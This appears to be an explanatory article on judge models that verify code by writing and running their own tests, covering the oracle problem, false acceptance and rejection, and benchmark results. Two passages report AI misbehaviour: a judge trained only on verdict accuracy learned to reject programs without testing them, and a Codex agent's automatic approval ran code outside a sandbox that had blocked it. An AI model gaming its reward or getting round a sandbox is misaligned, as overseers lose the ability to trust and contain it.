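# Judge models that write their own tests to verify code when no reference tests exist

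## What it means to judge code without reference tests

Judging a program means deciding whether it does what its task description requires. Programmers and researchers usually do this by running the program on tests. *Reference tests* are tests that come with the task and that everyone treats as the standard of correctness, and they make judging mostly mechanical. Much code comes without them. A language model can then act as the judge, either by reading the program and giving an opinion or by writing its own tests and running the program on them.

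A *judge model* is a language model that decides whether a program is correct, or which of several programs is best. Each program it judges is a *candidate*, the task description is the *specification*, and the tests the judge writes for the task are *self-written tests*. The main difficulty with self-written tests is that nobody has checked them beforehand, so when a candidate fails one, the fault may lie in the candidate or in the test.

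New programming problems often come without reference tests. Contest organisers keep their tests hidden, and Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, note that official judging systems usually return a verdict or a score without the input that caused the failure, and often limit submissions. People who ask an assistant for a script seldom attach tests either. For some jobs, such as web scraping or training an AI model, tests are hard to construct, as He, Shi and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Code to Courtroom*, their survey of judge models for software. Developers who train coding models also want synthetic tasks in bulk, each with an automatic way to grade answers; *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) describes one system that generates tests for such training. Changes to existing software can also lack reference tests, because the old tests describe what the project did before the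 change. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) examines tests that a model generates for each pull request, which is a proposed code change awaiting review.

### An input and an expected output

A unit test checks a small piece of a program, often a single function. The documentation for *unittest*, Python's built-in testing framework, describes a test case as something that "checks for a specific response to a particular set of inputs". *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (Chu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides a test case into a test prefix, which sets up the inputs and calls the code, and a test oracle, which specifies how a correct program should behave. For a function max(a, b), the prefix might call max(3, 5) and the oracle would check that the result is 5. Tests in real projects can need much more setup, such as a stand-in for a network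 connection, but for most purposes a test is an input plus an *expected output*, the result that a correct program must give according to the test.

The expected output of a test is harder to produce than the input. Any list of numbers can be an input for a sorting function, and a short script can generate thousands of them. But writing down the expected output requires solving the task, at least for that input. Software engineers call this the *test oracle problem*. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the subject, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. They point out that researchers had by then worked on generating test inputs automatically for nearly four decades and made many significant advances, but that none of those advances helps with checking whether the output is right.

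An oracle need not be a computer program. Howden, in a 1981 passage that the software-testing site DevelopSense reproduces, allowed for tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal descriptions of requirements. Barr and colleagues sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from:

- In 317 of them it comes from a formal specification, precise enough for a machine to check against.
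- In 245, researchers derive it from something else, such as an earlier version of the program.
- In 76 it is implicit: a crash is almost always a fault, whatever the program is for.
- The remaining 56 deal with having no automatic oracle, so that a human must look at the output and decide.

A judge model facing a new task is usually close to that last situation. It can detect a crash, but it rarely has a formal specification or a trusted earlier version of the code. Instead, it works from a description in ordinary language, which it has to interpret as a human tester used to.

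There is some direct evidence that when models write incorrect tests, the mistake is usually in the expected output. In a preliminary study for *Nexus* (2025), a system for generating test oracles, GPT-4.1-nano wrote complete tests from the task descriptions in seven benchmarks, and the researchers manually identified the cause of each incorrect test. On HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python problems, 88.89% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output and 11.11% had a bad input. On five of the other benchmarks, the share with wrong expected outputs was between about 80% and 91%, and on the last one no error came from the input. These figures come from one small model and don't measure how often tests are wrong, so they support little beyond the claim that the expected output is harder to get right than the input.

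*CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark for judge models, has a separate task for the hard part of writing a test, getting the expected output right. The judge receives a problem statement and two tests, only one of which has the correct expected output, and must pick that test without any reference code. To build the pairs, the researchers gave a coding model the statement and a test input, had it produce the output, and compared the result with the known answer.

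Some tasks may have several correct outputs, so a test can't always compare an answer with a single expected one. If the specification asks for any shortest route through a maze, for example, the test needs a *checker*, a small program that determines whether a given answer is acceptable. Six of the 39 contest problems in Deng and colleagues' benchmark allowed several valid outputs and needed custom checkers. Checkers can contain mistakes too. *Klear-CodeTest* has a model write the checker and then has a model review and repair it. On a sample of 700 problems, the review and repair clearly improved the pass rate.

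### Reading the code and running it

He and colleagues define a judge model as a function that takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item or items to judge, and optionally a reference such as a known correct solution. It returns a result and, if wanted, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The evaluation can be point-wise (one candidate by itself), pair-wise (two candidates against each other) or list-wise (a ranking of more than two), so the result can be a grade, an ordering or a single best choice.

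A judge that correctly picks the best of ten candidate programs can still return an incorrect one, because all ten may be incorrect. Accepting or rejecting a single candidate requires an absolute standard, and without reference tests that standard has to come from the specification.

A judge can reach its result by reading the code alone. *JURIST* (2026), which trains small judge models to select among candidates, uses a five-step prompt. Before choosing, the judge checks that the code is complete and syntactically valid, walks through the logic line by line, thinks up boundary inputs and works out how the code would handle them, checks the input and output format, and looks for problems such as infinite loops or division by zero. The third step resembles testing, except that the judge predicts what the program would do instead of running it.

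The judge that Deng and colleagues built receives the problem statement and the candidate's source code, but not the official tests or a reference solution. It can run Python code and shell commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment for executing programs. It constructs inputs, runs the candidate on them and examines the output, then gives a verdict and a diagnosis. If it suspects a failure other than a compile error, it also provides a small program that generates an input meant to break the candidate.

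Running code lets a judge observe what it would otherwise have to predict, and those predictions can be very wrong. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), a judge based on Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct read answers to 421 Python problems alongside a reference for each, and marked every answer correct or incorrect. One of the models that wrote the answers had started to produce invalid Python, mostly code with an extra or mismatched closing bracket, for reasons Fetanat could not identify. The judge accepted 60.56% of that model's invalid answers, even though Python cannot run such code and none of the invalid answers passed the execution tests. This was a single, extreme incident with an older judge, so we can learn little from it about how reading and running compare on ordinary code.

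Running a candidate in a sandbox shows its actual output but not the expected output. If the candidate returns 2.5, the judge still has to determine from the specification whether 2.5 is correct.

### An example: the median of a list

Suppose the specification requires a function that returns the median of a non-empty list of numbers, taking the lower of the two middle values when the length is even. Three candidates come in:

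```python
def A(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[(len(xs) - 1) // 2]

def B(xs):
    return xs[(len(xs) - 1) // 2]

def C(xs):
    s, n = sorted(xs), len(xs)
    return (s[(n - 1) // 2] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

Python counts positions from zero, and // divides and rounds down. In a list of length n, position (n-1)//2 is therefore the middle, or the lower middle if n is even. A sorts the list and takes the element at that position, which is correct. B takes the element at the same position without sorting. C sorts, but averages the two middle values when n is even.

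A judge with no reference tests writes three of its own. The first has the input [1,2,3] and the expected output 2. This test is correct, but all three candidates pass it, so it doesn't help the judge choose between them. The second has the input [3,1,2] and the same expected output, and candidate B fails it by returning 1. The third has the input [1,2,3,4] and the expected output 2.5, which is wrong because the correct output is the lower middle value, 2.

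This mistake is easy to make. In Python's *statistics* module, median averages the two middle values, while median_low returns the smaller one. For the list [1,3,5,7], they return 4.0 and 3. A judge that assumes the ordinary meaning of "median" and overlooks the second half of the specification will get 2.5.

A table of which candidates pass which tests is a *pass matrix*. Here it looks like this:

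| Input | Expected output | A (correct) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] | 2 | pass | pass | pass |
| [3,1,2] | 2 | pass | fail | pass |
| [1,2,3,4] | 2.5 (wrong) | fail | fail | pass |
| **Tests passed** | | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Tests passed once the last expected output is 2** | | 3 | 2 | 2 |

If the judge only counts passes, C wins with a perfect score even though it is incorrect. Changing one number in one test puts A first.

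The judge can't tell from the pass matrix alone that the test is wrong. A good, difficult test would also fail two candidates and pass one if A and B shared a bug. To discover the error, the judge has to work out the answer for [1,2,3,4] again from the specification.

### False rejection and false acceptance

The example contains two different defects. The third test is a *wrong test* because its expected output contradicts the specification. A correct program returns 2 and fails this test, so a judge that relies on the test rejects the program, an error called *false rejection*.

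Deleting the third test leaves the judge with no grounds for choosing between A and C, because both pass the two tests that remain. Those tests are correct, but neither uses a list of even length, the only kind on which C fails. They form a *weak suite*, a set of correct tests that an incorrect program can still pass. A judge that relies on this suite accepts C, an error called *false acceptance*.

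The *false rejection rate* is the share of correct programs that the judge rejects, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of incorrect programs that it accepts. Suppose the judge accepts a candidate only if it passes every test. With the first test alone, the false acceptance rate is two out of two. Adding the second test lowers it to one out of two. Adding the wrong third test leaves it unchanged, because C still passes, and raises the false rejection rate from zero to one out of one. With the corrected third test, both rates are zero. A single test on [4,1,3,2] could have replaced all three, because the correct answer is 2, while B returns 1 and C returns 2.5.

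Barr and colleagues formalise the same distinction by comparing an oracle D with an ideal oracle G that always gives the right answer. D is *sound* if D(a) implies G(a), meaning that every behaviour a it accepts is correct, and *complete* if G(a) implies D(a), meaning that it accepts every correct behaviour. False acceptance is therefore a failure of soundness, and false rejection a failure of completeness. These definitions apply to individual behaviours, though, and every test in a weak suite can be sound for its own input. The error occurs when the judge generalises from a handful of inputs to a verdict on the whole program.

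Reference tests have these defects too. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) compares judge models' verdicts with the results of tests from CoderEval, a benchmark of 460 Java and Python problems. It warns that if an incorrect function passes the tests, a judge that rightly calls it wrong will look mistaken. When the researchers tried functions with empty bodies, one passed its tests. Tests can also reject correct programs. Fetanat found that the problem statements in MBPP, a common Python benchmark, omit the function name that the tests call, so a program can fail just because it uses a different name. When Fetanat supplied the names and generated new answers, the estimated chance that at least one of 128 attempts would pass rose from 12.45% to 79.38%.

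Adding tests makes a judge more likely to catch a wrong program, but also more likely to reject a correct one, because each self-written test may have the wrong expected output. Suppose that each test is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, that each input has one right answer, and that the judge accepts only programs that pass all k tests. The judge then rejects a correct program with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 5%, the judge rejects a correct program about 40% of the time with ten tests and about 64% of the time with twenty. This is a reason to consider rules that tolerate some failed tests.

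Deng and colleagues stress that finding a valid input that breaks the candidate proves it incorrect, but failing to find one does not prove it correct. In their experiments, an outside system confirms the break by comparing the candidate with a reference solution. A new task has no reference solution, so unless the candidate crashes or runs out of time, the counterexample is only as reliable as the judge's own idea of the right answer.

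How a judge should balance false acceptances against false rejections depends on how its verdict is used. Deng and colleagues note that a false acceptance ends a model's step-by-step repair of its own program with the bug still in place, while a false rejection can throw away the correct program when a model is choosing among finished ones. They tried penalising their judge during training for accepting incorrect programs. On their harder problems, the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 77.78% to 80.98%, but the false rejection rate rose from about 23% to about 37%, and they left the penalty out of the final version.

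## Whether running tests makes a judge more accurate than reading the code

Running tests lets a judge observe what the code does instead of predicting it, and this often makes the judge more accurate. But some models judge less accurately when they have a code tool, and the strongest models are already fairly accurate from reading alone.

### How accurate reading is

*CodeJudgeBench* is the main source of figures for judges that only read the code. Besides the test-judging task described earlier, it has a task in which the judge compares two programs. The problems come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems with their own tests. Strong models wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers labelled a solution good if it passed every test and bad if it failed any. They then paired a random good solution with a random bad one, dropping problems whose solutions were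 all good or all bad, which gave 2,103 pairs.

The judge gets the problem statement and two programs and must pick the correct one without running anything, so guessing would score 50%. General-purpose judges were told to write their own solution first and compare both programs with it. Of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, Gemini-2.5-Pro did best at 82.0%, and Claude-4-Sonnet scored 79.2%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better than models that don't. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 71.2%, while Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 58.3% and Self-Taught-70B, a much larger model trained as a judge, scored 57.4%.

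Choosing between two programs is easier than finding a correct one among several. In a variant with five solutions per problem, the judge got credit only if it preferred a correct solution to every incorrect one. Gemini-2.5-Pro succeeded 81.9% of the time when Claude-3.7-Sonnet had written the solutions, but only 42.5% when Gemini-2.5-Pro had. Claude-4-Sonnet's success rate as a judge fell similarly, from 73.5% to 44.3%, so the drop probably had more to do with subtler bugs than with a model judging its own work.

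Scoring programs one at a time also worked badly. When Qwen3-8B scored each program from 1 to 5, it gave both programs in a pair the same score 51.6% of the time.

Judges that only read code are also sensitive to things unrelated to correctness. Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points, and Claude-3.7-Sonnet tended to prefer whichever program came second. The July 2026 version of *CodeJudgeBench* adds that variable names and misleading comments also sway the judges. The wording of the prompt matters too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added irrelevant cues to code judges' prompts without changing the code. A distraction in the prompt lowered one GPT-based judge's accuracy at judging tests from 77.46% to 62.51%. Test results don't have this weakness, because comments don't change a program's output. But misleading comments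 could still affect how the judge chooses tests and interprets the results.

More recent models judge short programs very well by reading them, and their usual error seems to be rejecting correct code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, read 1,036 short Python and Java programs and say whether each was correct. On average, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 10.6% of the correct ones, with false rejections ranging from 1.9% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 24.8% for GPT-6 Luna. Farrag also cites a 2026 study of hardware designs in which twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs, while all but one accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

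Many of those rejections turned out to be right. The programs had passed strong public tests, but Farrag used the written requirements to look for inputs that made the programs fail. Among the supposedly correct programs that at least one judge had rejected, Farrag found 39 more defective ones. A judge had already named the defect in 29 of them, so reading the code can find bugs that a decent test suite misses. In 22 of the 39, the only fault appeared at a numeric limit, which ordinary tests seldom reach. With corrected labels, the false rejection rate fell to 3.7%.

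Farrag also checked whether test results help a judge that reads the code. Many specifications include a few worked examples, so he ran each program on them and put the results in the judge's prompt. For this comparison, the judges also had to explain any rejection and propose a fix, which made them stricter. Adding the results lowered the false rejection rate from 16.0% to 14.4% and the false acceptance rate by half a point. On the corrected labels, false rejection fell by only 0.4 points, too small a drop to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence about self-written tests, because a specification's examples are usually simple and a good judge can work them out without running anything. A judge that writes its own tests can target the cases where its verdict is uncertain.

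### Training a judge to use a code tool

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges that can run Python while they think. They call the system TIR-Judge. It judges answers of many kinds, including code, maths and ordinary chat, and works as follows:

1. The judge receives a user's request and one or more answers to it.
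2. It writes some reasoning and a piece of Python code.
3. An interpreter runs the code and adds the output to the judge's context. If the code crashes, the judge gets only the last line of the error message.
4. The judge continues reasoning with the output in view, and may write more code.
5. It finishes with a score, or with the answer it prefers.

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and receives a reward for each. The reward for one attempt is

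R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × [R_t = 1 and R_f = 1])

R_c is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. R_t is 1 if all the code ran without errors and the judge made at most three tool calls. R_f is 1 if the output has the required format. The square bracket equals 1 when R_t and R_f are both 1, and 0 otherwise. A correct verdict therefore gets a reward of 1 if both conditions hold and 0.1 if either fails, for example because the code crashed or the judge made a fourth call. A wrong verdict always gets 0. For questions about safety or general helpfulness, R_f also requires that the judge make no tool calls, so that it learns not to run code when there is nothing to compute. A single script can run a candidate on dozens of inputs, so the judge can still run many tests within three calls.

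TIR-Judge has two versions. For TIR-Judge-Distill, Xu and colleagues had a stronger teacher model, Gemini-2.5-Flash with code execution, judge the training examples. They trained the smaller model to imitate about 10,000 of the teacher's attempts that reached the right verdict, then applied reinforcement learning. For TIR-Judge-Zero, they used no teacher and started with reinforcement learning. The resulting model then produced four attempts per example, and the researchers kept at most one successful attempt for each, preferring short ones with few tool calls. They trained the original model on these attempts, applied reinforcement learning again, and repeated the cycle.

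The table gives the percentage of pairs from *CodeJudgeBench* that each judge got right in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

| Judge | Reading only | Given a code tool | Trained with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.8 | 54.9 | 69.3 (Zero), 70.0 (Distill) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 66.5 | 66.3 | |
| RRM-32B | 76.3 | | |

Giving Qwen3-8B the tool lowered its score by almost six points. Xu and colleagues think the untrained model isn't good enough at writing code to benefit. Its code had syntax errors about 5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for TIR-Judge-Zero. Gemini-2.5-Flash's score barely changed. On some other benchmarks it did worse with tools, and it sometimes kept calling the tool until it hit the turn limit without finishing.

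After training, the 8B judge gained 8.5 points over the original model without tools. Training without a teacher worked about as well as training with one, and a 4B model trained without a teacher scored slightly higher, at 70.8%. These gains combine the effects of the tool and of extra training in judging, so Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data with code execution switched off. The judge with the tool was consistently more accurate on reasoning and on following precise instructions, and slightly less accurate on chat and safety. The tool itself therefore improves accuracy, at least for questions that involve computation.

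Model size mattered at least as much as the tool. RRM-32B, which has four times as many parameters and only reads the code, beat every version of TIR-Judge on code. Longer reasoning may matter a lot too. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its extended thinking mode off, whereas *CodeJudgeBench* reports 71.2% for the same model with thinking on and no tools. These numbers are only roughly comparable because the set-ups differ. Gemini-2.5-Flash, for example, scored 77.2% in *CodeJudgeBench*'s experiments and 66.5% in Xu and colleagues'. Still, it's quite possible that letting the 8B model think for longer would have helped as much as the tool and the training together.

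A judge can also use a code tool without writing tests. TIR-Judge's prompt suggests using Python to count words, check capital letters or verify a calculation, as well as to run test cases. In one published example, a user wants a letter written entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. The judge writes a few lines of code, finds that both answers have enough Os but one contains lower-case letters, and picks the other. Qwen3-8B, reading the same answers, miscounts the Os in both and picks the wrong one. This example shows why a tool helps a language model, but the judge's code is not a test with an input and an expected output. The accuracy figures therefore measure the value of access to Python, and self-written tests account for only an unknown part of that value.

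### Newer models and harder problems

Deng and colleagues' agentic judge is more relevant to the question because it is designed to construct inputs that break a candidate program. They compared the same models with and without tools on their benchmark of 900 contest programs. They also measured how often a judge produced a valid input that broke an incorrect program, using this benchmark and a second one combined.

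| Judge | Verdicts right, easier problems (%) | Verdicts right, harder problems (%) | Incorrect programs broken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reading only | 66.4 | 64.6 | 16.1 |
| Same model with tools | 85.6 | 65.3 | 40.6 |
| Same model with tools, after training | 94.2 | 84.5 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, reading only | 74.9 | 68.7 | 31.3 |
| Same model with tools | 96.3 | 77.6 | 57.8 |
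| Claude Opus 4.8, reading only | 94.8 | 82.4 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.5, reading only | 94.4 | 90.8 | 81.5 |

Two thirds of the programs are incorrect, so a judge that rejected everything would be right about 67% of the time. The 35B model did no better than that when it only read the code. Tools helped it a great deal on the easier problems but hardly at all on the harder ones until it received special training. DeepSeek's larger model gained from tools on both without such training, which is the best evidence here that running code helps when a bug is hard to see.

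Without running any code, GPT-5.5 gave more accurate verdicts on the harder problems than the trained 35B judge did with tools, and it found failing inputs for more of the incorrect programs. A strong model that only reads the code can therefore be more accurate than a weaker model that runs tests. Deng and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 only without tools, so we can't tell how much running tests would have helped them.

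On the hard part of the second benchmark, however, tools made two judges accept more bad code. The benchmark contains only faulty programs, and those in the hard part had passed the contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. With tools, the false acceptance rate rose from 12.4% to 32.6% for the untrained 35B model and from 26.9% to 36.8% for DeepSeek's model. The judge may write a few tests, see the program pass them all, and conclude too quickly that it is correct. Part of the 35B model's increase could also come from its rejecting nearly everything when it only read the code, which scores well on a benchmark with no correct programs. After training, its false acceptance rate fell to 16.6%.

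Training doesn't necessarily teach a judge to test. In one experimental run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the judge only for the right verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were incorrect, the judge could do well by rejecting programs without examining them, and its tool use fell from 4.9 calls per program to less than one. Its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. In the final system, the judge earns 0.05 for correctly rejecting a program and another 0.75 for an input that actually breaks it. TIR-Judge's reward gives a correct verdict the same credit whether or not a test supports it.

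Tools also have mixed effects outside contest problems. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges on whether an AI agent completed a task on a computer, such as copying a code repository to the right folder. Tools that let the judge inspect the record of the agent's actions raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) from 68.6% to 80.9%, but lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 77.6% to 70.4%. The two models used different agent software, which may explain some of the difference. These tasks don't involve judging code, but the results suggest that even recent models can lose accuracy when given tools.

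In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis and colleagues (2025) gave judge models tools for checking answers, such as code execution and web search, and tested them on existing datasets and on new, harder ones. The tools often improved the judgments, most of all on advanced coding answers. Results on advanced maths were more mixed. They warn that the tools add cost and complexity and won't suit every use.

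Some judges that only read code do as well as methods that use execution, or better. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026), in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge*, trained small models to tell correct code from incorrect code by reading it. These models beat RankEF, an older ranking model that draws on information from execution, and were competitive with models 5 to 25 times their size. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) compared ways to filter training data and found that a judge that read the solutions did about as well as structured test suites.

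### Combining the two

*Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* (ICLR 2026) compares having the judge generate and run unit tests with having it predict from the code whether the program is correct. Both strategies struggle on harder problems, and combining them consistently does better than either alone. This makes sense if the two make different mistakes. For example, a judge reading the code may notice an overflow at a numeric limit that no test reaches, while a test can expose a wrong index that the judge overlooked when reading.

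Another way to combine them is to run the candidate first and judge its outputs afterwards. In *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026), a model gets the specification, an input and the candidate's actual output, and says whether that output is correct. The model doesn't have to predict what the candidate will do. It also doesn't have to write the expected output itself, which is especially hard when the output is a complicated object. The risk is that the judge sees an output, such as candidate C's 2.5 in the median example, before working out its own answer, and accepts it because it looks reasonable.

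### Evidence has to be independent and has to differ

A pipeline with several checking steps can do worse than asking the model directly. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, applied MARCH, a published system for checking claims, to pairs of programs from *CodeJudgeBench*. MARCH runs no tests. One copy of the model reads a program and judges whether it is correct. A second copy splits that judgment into separate claims. A third checks each claim against the problem and the program, without access to the first copy's reasoning. MARCH then picks the program with more claims that pass this check.

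MARCH picked the correct program in 20.7% of comparisons. The same models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, picked correctly 73.4% of the time when asked directly. MARCH scored below chance because it usually declared a tie. It was much less accurate than the direct judge at every difficulty, with 28.7% correct against the direct judge's 94.3% on easy problems, and 13.5% against 45.1% on hard ones.

Aly and colleagues identify two conditions that the evidence must meet, and MARCH failed both. First, the evidence must be independent of the program under review. MARCH's checker had little evidence besides the program itself, and it agreed with 80.7% of the claims. Second, the evidence must differ between the two candidates. In 76.6% of comparisons, MARCH generated identical questions about both programs, so the answers couldn't distinguish them. When the researchers excluded the comparisons with identical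 questions, accuracy on the remaining half rose to 36.9%, still far below the direct judge's.

The same conditions apply to self-written tests. In the median example, the test on [1,2,3] gives the same evidence for all three candidates. If the judge runs candidate C on [1,2,3,4], sees 2.5, and records that as the expected output, C will pass the test whatever the specification says, because the expected output came from C. The test on [4,1,3,2] meets both conditions if the judge works out the expected output from the specification. When there is only one candidate, the second condition is that a plausible wrong program would fail the test.

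### When running the code is impossible or unsafe

Sometimes a judge can't run the candidate program, which may need a private database, special hardware or a paid online service, or may take days to finish. *CodeJudgeBench* leaves execution out partly because maintaining environments for large numbers of programs is expensive. Even when everything works, running code can use many tokens and take a long time. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin and Wang (2026) found that software-repair agents ran tests 8.8 times per task on average. Forbidding Claude Code to run anything saved 56–62% of the tokens and about half the time. They also found that the benefit of execution was concentrated in some tasks, which suggests that a judge could often read first and run code only when it is unsure.

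A faulty environment can also make a correct program look wrong. Farrag reused another research team's code for running tests, and that code counted the time needed to start each process toward the time limit. On a busy computer, this made many correct programs fail their own tests. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a related problem with verifiers, which are programs that AI agents write to check whether a task has been done correctly. For eight verifiers, the agents never got their own intended solution to pass completely, and those verifiers later rejected all 72 correct cases they faced. A judge shouldn't count a test that couldn't run as a failure by the candidate.

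A judge that can't run code can still parse it to check the syntax, but has to rely on reading for everything else. Parsing would have caught the extra brackets in the invalid programs that Fetanat's judge accepted.

Execution can also be dangerous, since a candidate might delete files or send data elsewhere, through a bug or by design. The usual protection is a sandbox, but the judge may get around it. In one of Farrag's comparisons, OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, was allowed to use Python while reviewing programs. When the sandbox blocked Python, the agent's automatic approval system let it run the code outside the sandbox. These were short, harmless benchmark functions, but the same settings would have let an untrusted program run on the researcher's computer. A judge that executes unknown code needs a sandbox that neither it nor an automatic approval step can switch off.

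## Writing the tests: choosing inputs and working out the expected outputs

A judge that decides to run a candidate program has to choose inputs on which a wrong program is likely to fail, then work out what a correct program would return for each. A model can do both in one step, but several research groups separate the two tasks because the inputs that expose bugs tend to be the ones whose correct outputs are hard to work out.

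### Choosing the inputs

The simplest method is to show the model the specification and ask for tests. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* compares this with two prompts that contain more information:

- The *Minimal* prompt contains only the problem description and asks the model to include some non-trivial inputs.
- The *Structured* prompt adds one candidate and the tests from the Minimal prompt. It asks for a more complete set that targets edge cases and logic the earlier tests barely exercise.
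- The *Contrastive* prompt contains the description, several candidates and an initial set of tests. It asks for new tests that at least one of the candidates fails.

The researchers used the tests to filter training data. Models trained on solutions that passed the richer tests wrote better code, which is indirect evidence that those tests were better.

In the median example, a model given a Minimal prompt might produce only lists of odd length. A model that also sees candidate C may notice that C averages two elements and try a list where those elements differ. But seeing a candidate may also lead the model to repeat its mistakes.

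A wrong test can satisfy the Contrastive prompt. Both A and B fail the test that expects 2.5 for [1,2,3,4], and the prompt requires nothing more. If every candidate is correct, the model can only comply by writing a wrong test, so a judge that uses this kind of prompt should let the model answer that it found no test that meets the requirement.

A judge can generate tests independently or one after another, with the earlier ones in view. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* reports that the sequential approach produces more accurate and more diverse test suites. The gain in diversity makes sense, since a model given the same prompt ten times will often return the same obvious test. But a misreading in an early test can carry over into later ones, so their errors may be less independent.

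Another option is to generate more tests than needed and keep a good subset. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) asks the model for general, corner and difficult cases, then selects tests that together run as many branches of the solution code as possible. It also selects tests with varied expected outputs, because if every test expects True, a function that always returns True will pass them all.

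### Generating inputs with a program

The model can write a short program, or generator, that produces inputs instead of writing them directly. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to September 2026, points out that this changes the resources needed for testing, because one generator can supply inputs for many runs. A generator can also produce inputs that would be impractical for a model to write out, such as a list of 100,000 numbers to check running time. When inputs must follow a strict format, some systems have the model write a grammar, a formal description of the allowed inputs, and generate inputs from that.

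A generator doesn't provide expected outputs, but it can show the judge which outputs are worth working out. With two candidates, the judge can run both on random inputs until they disagree:

```python
import random

while True:
    n = random.randint(1, 6)
    xs = [random.randint(-9, 9) for _ in range(n)]
    if A(xs) != C(xs):
        print(xs, A(xs), C(xs))
        break
```

For candidates A and C from the median example, this loop stops at an even-length list whose two middle values differ. The judge then needs only one expected output to choose between them. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, S*, which selects a program by comparing candidates in pairs using generated tests.

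If the specification allows only one right answer and the two programs give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong. Matching outputs are much weaker evidence that the programs are correct, because both may have the same bug. A real search needs a limit on attempts, since this loop would never end if the two programs were equivalent.

### Predicting the expected output

Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, measured what happens when a model chooses the input and works out the output in separate steps. In their system, ConVerTest, the model first writes *stubs*, which contain the set-up and the input but no expected output. It then completes each stub several times, and the system keeps the most common completion. The system compares completions by their syntax trees, so two that differ only in variable names count as the same answer.

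The table shows the percentage of tests that a reference solution passed. BigCodeBench-Hard has tasks that call many software libraries, and LBPP consists of 161 hand-written Python problems.

| Model | Benchmark | Whole test in one step | Stub, then one completion | Stub, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | BigCodeBench-Hard | 61 | 68 | 72 |
| GPT-5-mini | LBPP | 70 | 74 | 77 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | BigCodeBench-Hard | 62 | 70 | 76 |
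| Qwen3-Coder-480B | LBPP | 54 | 60 | 73 |
| Gemma 3.3 12B | BigCodeBench-Hard | 35 | 45 | 51 |
| Gemma 3.3 12B | LBPP | 38 | 45 | 53 |

Separating the steps helped every model, and voting helped further. The tests also ran more of the reference code than before, so the models probably weren't just switching to easier inputs. But even with voting, at least 23% of the tests in every row were wrong.

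The methods for finding an expected output fail in different ways. With *direct prediction*, the model writes the answer immediately, which works for short calculations but often fails for longer ones. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model had to write tests for a function that converts seconds to whole minutes. For an input of 3660 + 60 + 60 + 1 seconds, it gave the expected output as 3 instead of 63.

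*Reasoning first* means that the model writes out the calculation before the answer. This prevents many arithmetic slips, but the answer will still be wrong if the model misread the specification. Taherkhani and colleagues examined 100 invalid tests, and better arithmetic would have prevented few of the mistakes. In 28 tests, the expected behaviour wasn't in the specification. Another 15 came from misunderstanding the function's logic, 12 from misreading an edge case, and 12 from an ambiguous or incomplete description. Most of the rest called a library function incorrectly.

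With a *majority vote*, the model works out the answer several times and the judge takes the most common result. Suppose there are only two possible answers, such as 2 and 2.5 for the median of [1,2,3,4], and the model votes nine times independently. The majority is right about 73% of the time if each vote has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 27% of the time if that chance is 40%. Voting therefore removes occasional slips but makes a model's usual misreading look more certain.

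### Running a slow solution or checking properties

The judge can also compute expected outputs by writing its own solution and running it. This solution can be very slow, so the judge can choose the simplest method rather than an efficient one. For the median, it can remove the smallest and largest elements until at most two remain:

```python
def slow_median(xs):
    xs = list(xs)
    while len(xs) > 2:
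        xs.remove(min(xs))
        xs.remove(max(xs))
    return min(xs)
```

For [1,2,3,4], this removes 1 and 4 and returns 2, the correct answer. With an input generator, it can produce thousands of expected outputs without the model calculating any of them itself. It also works differently from all three candidates, so it is less likely to contain the same programming error.

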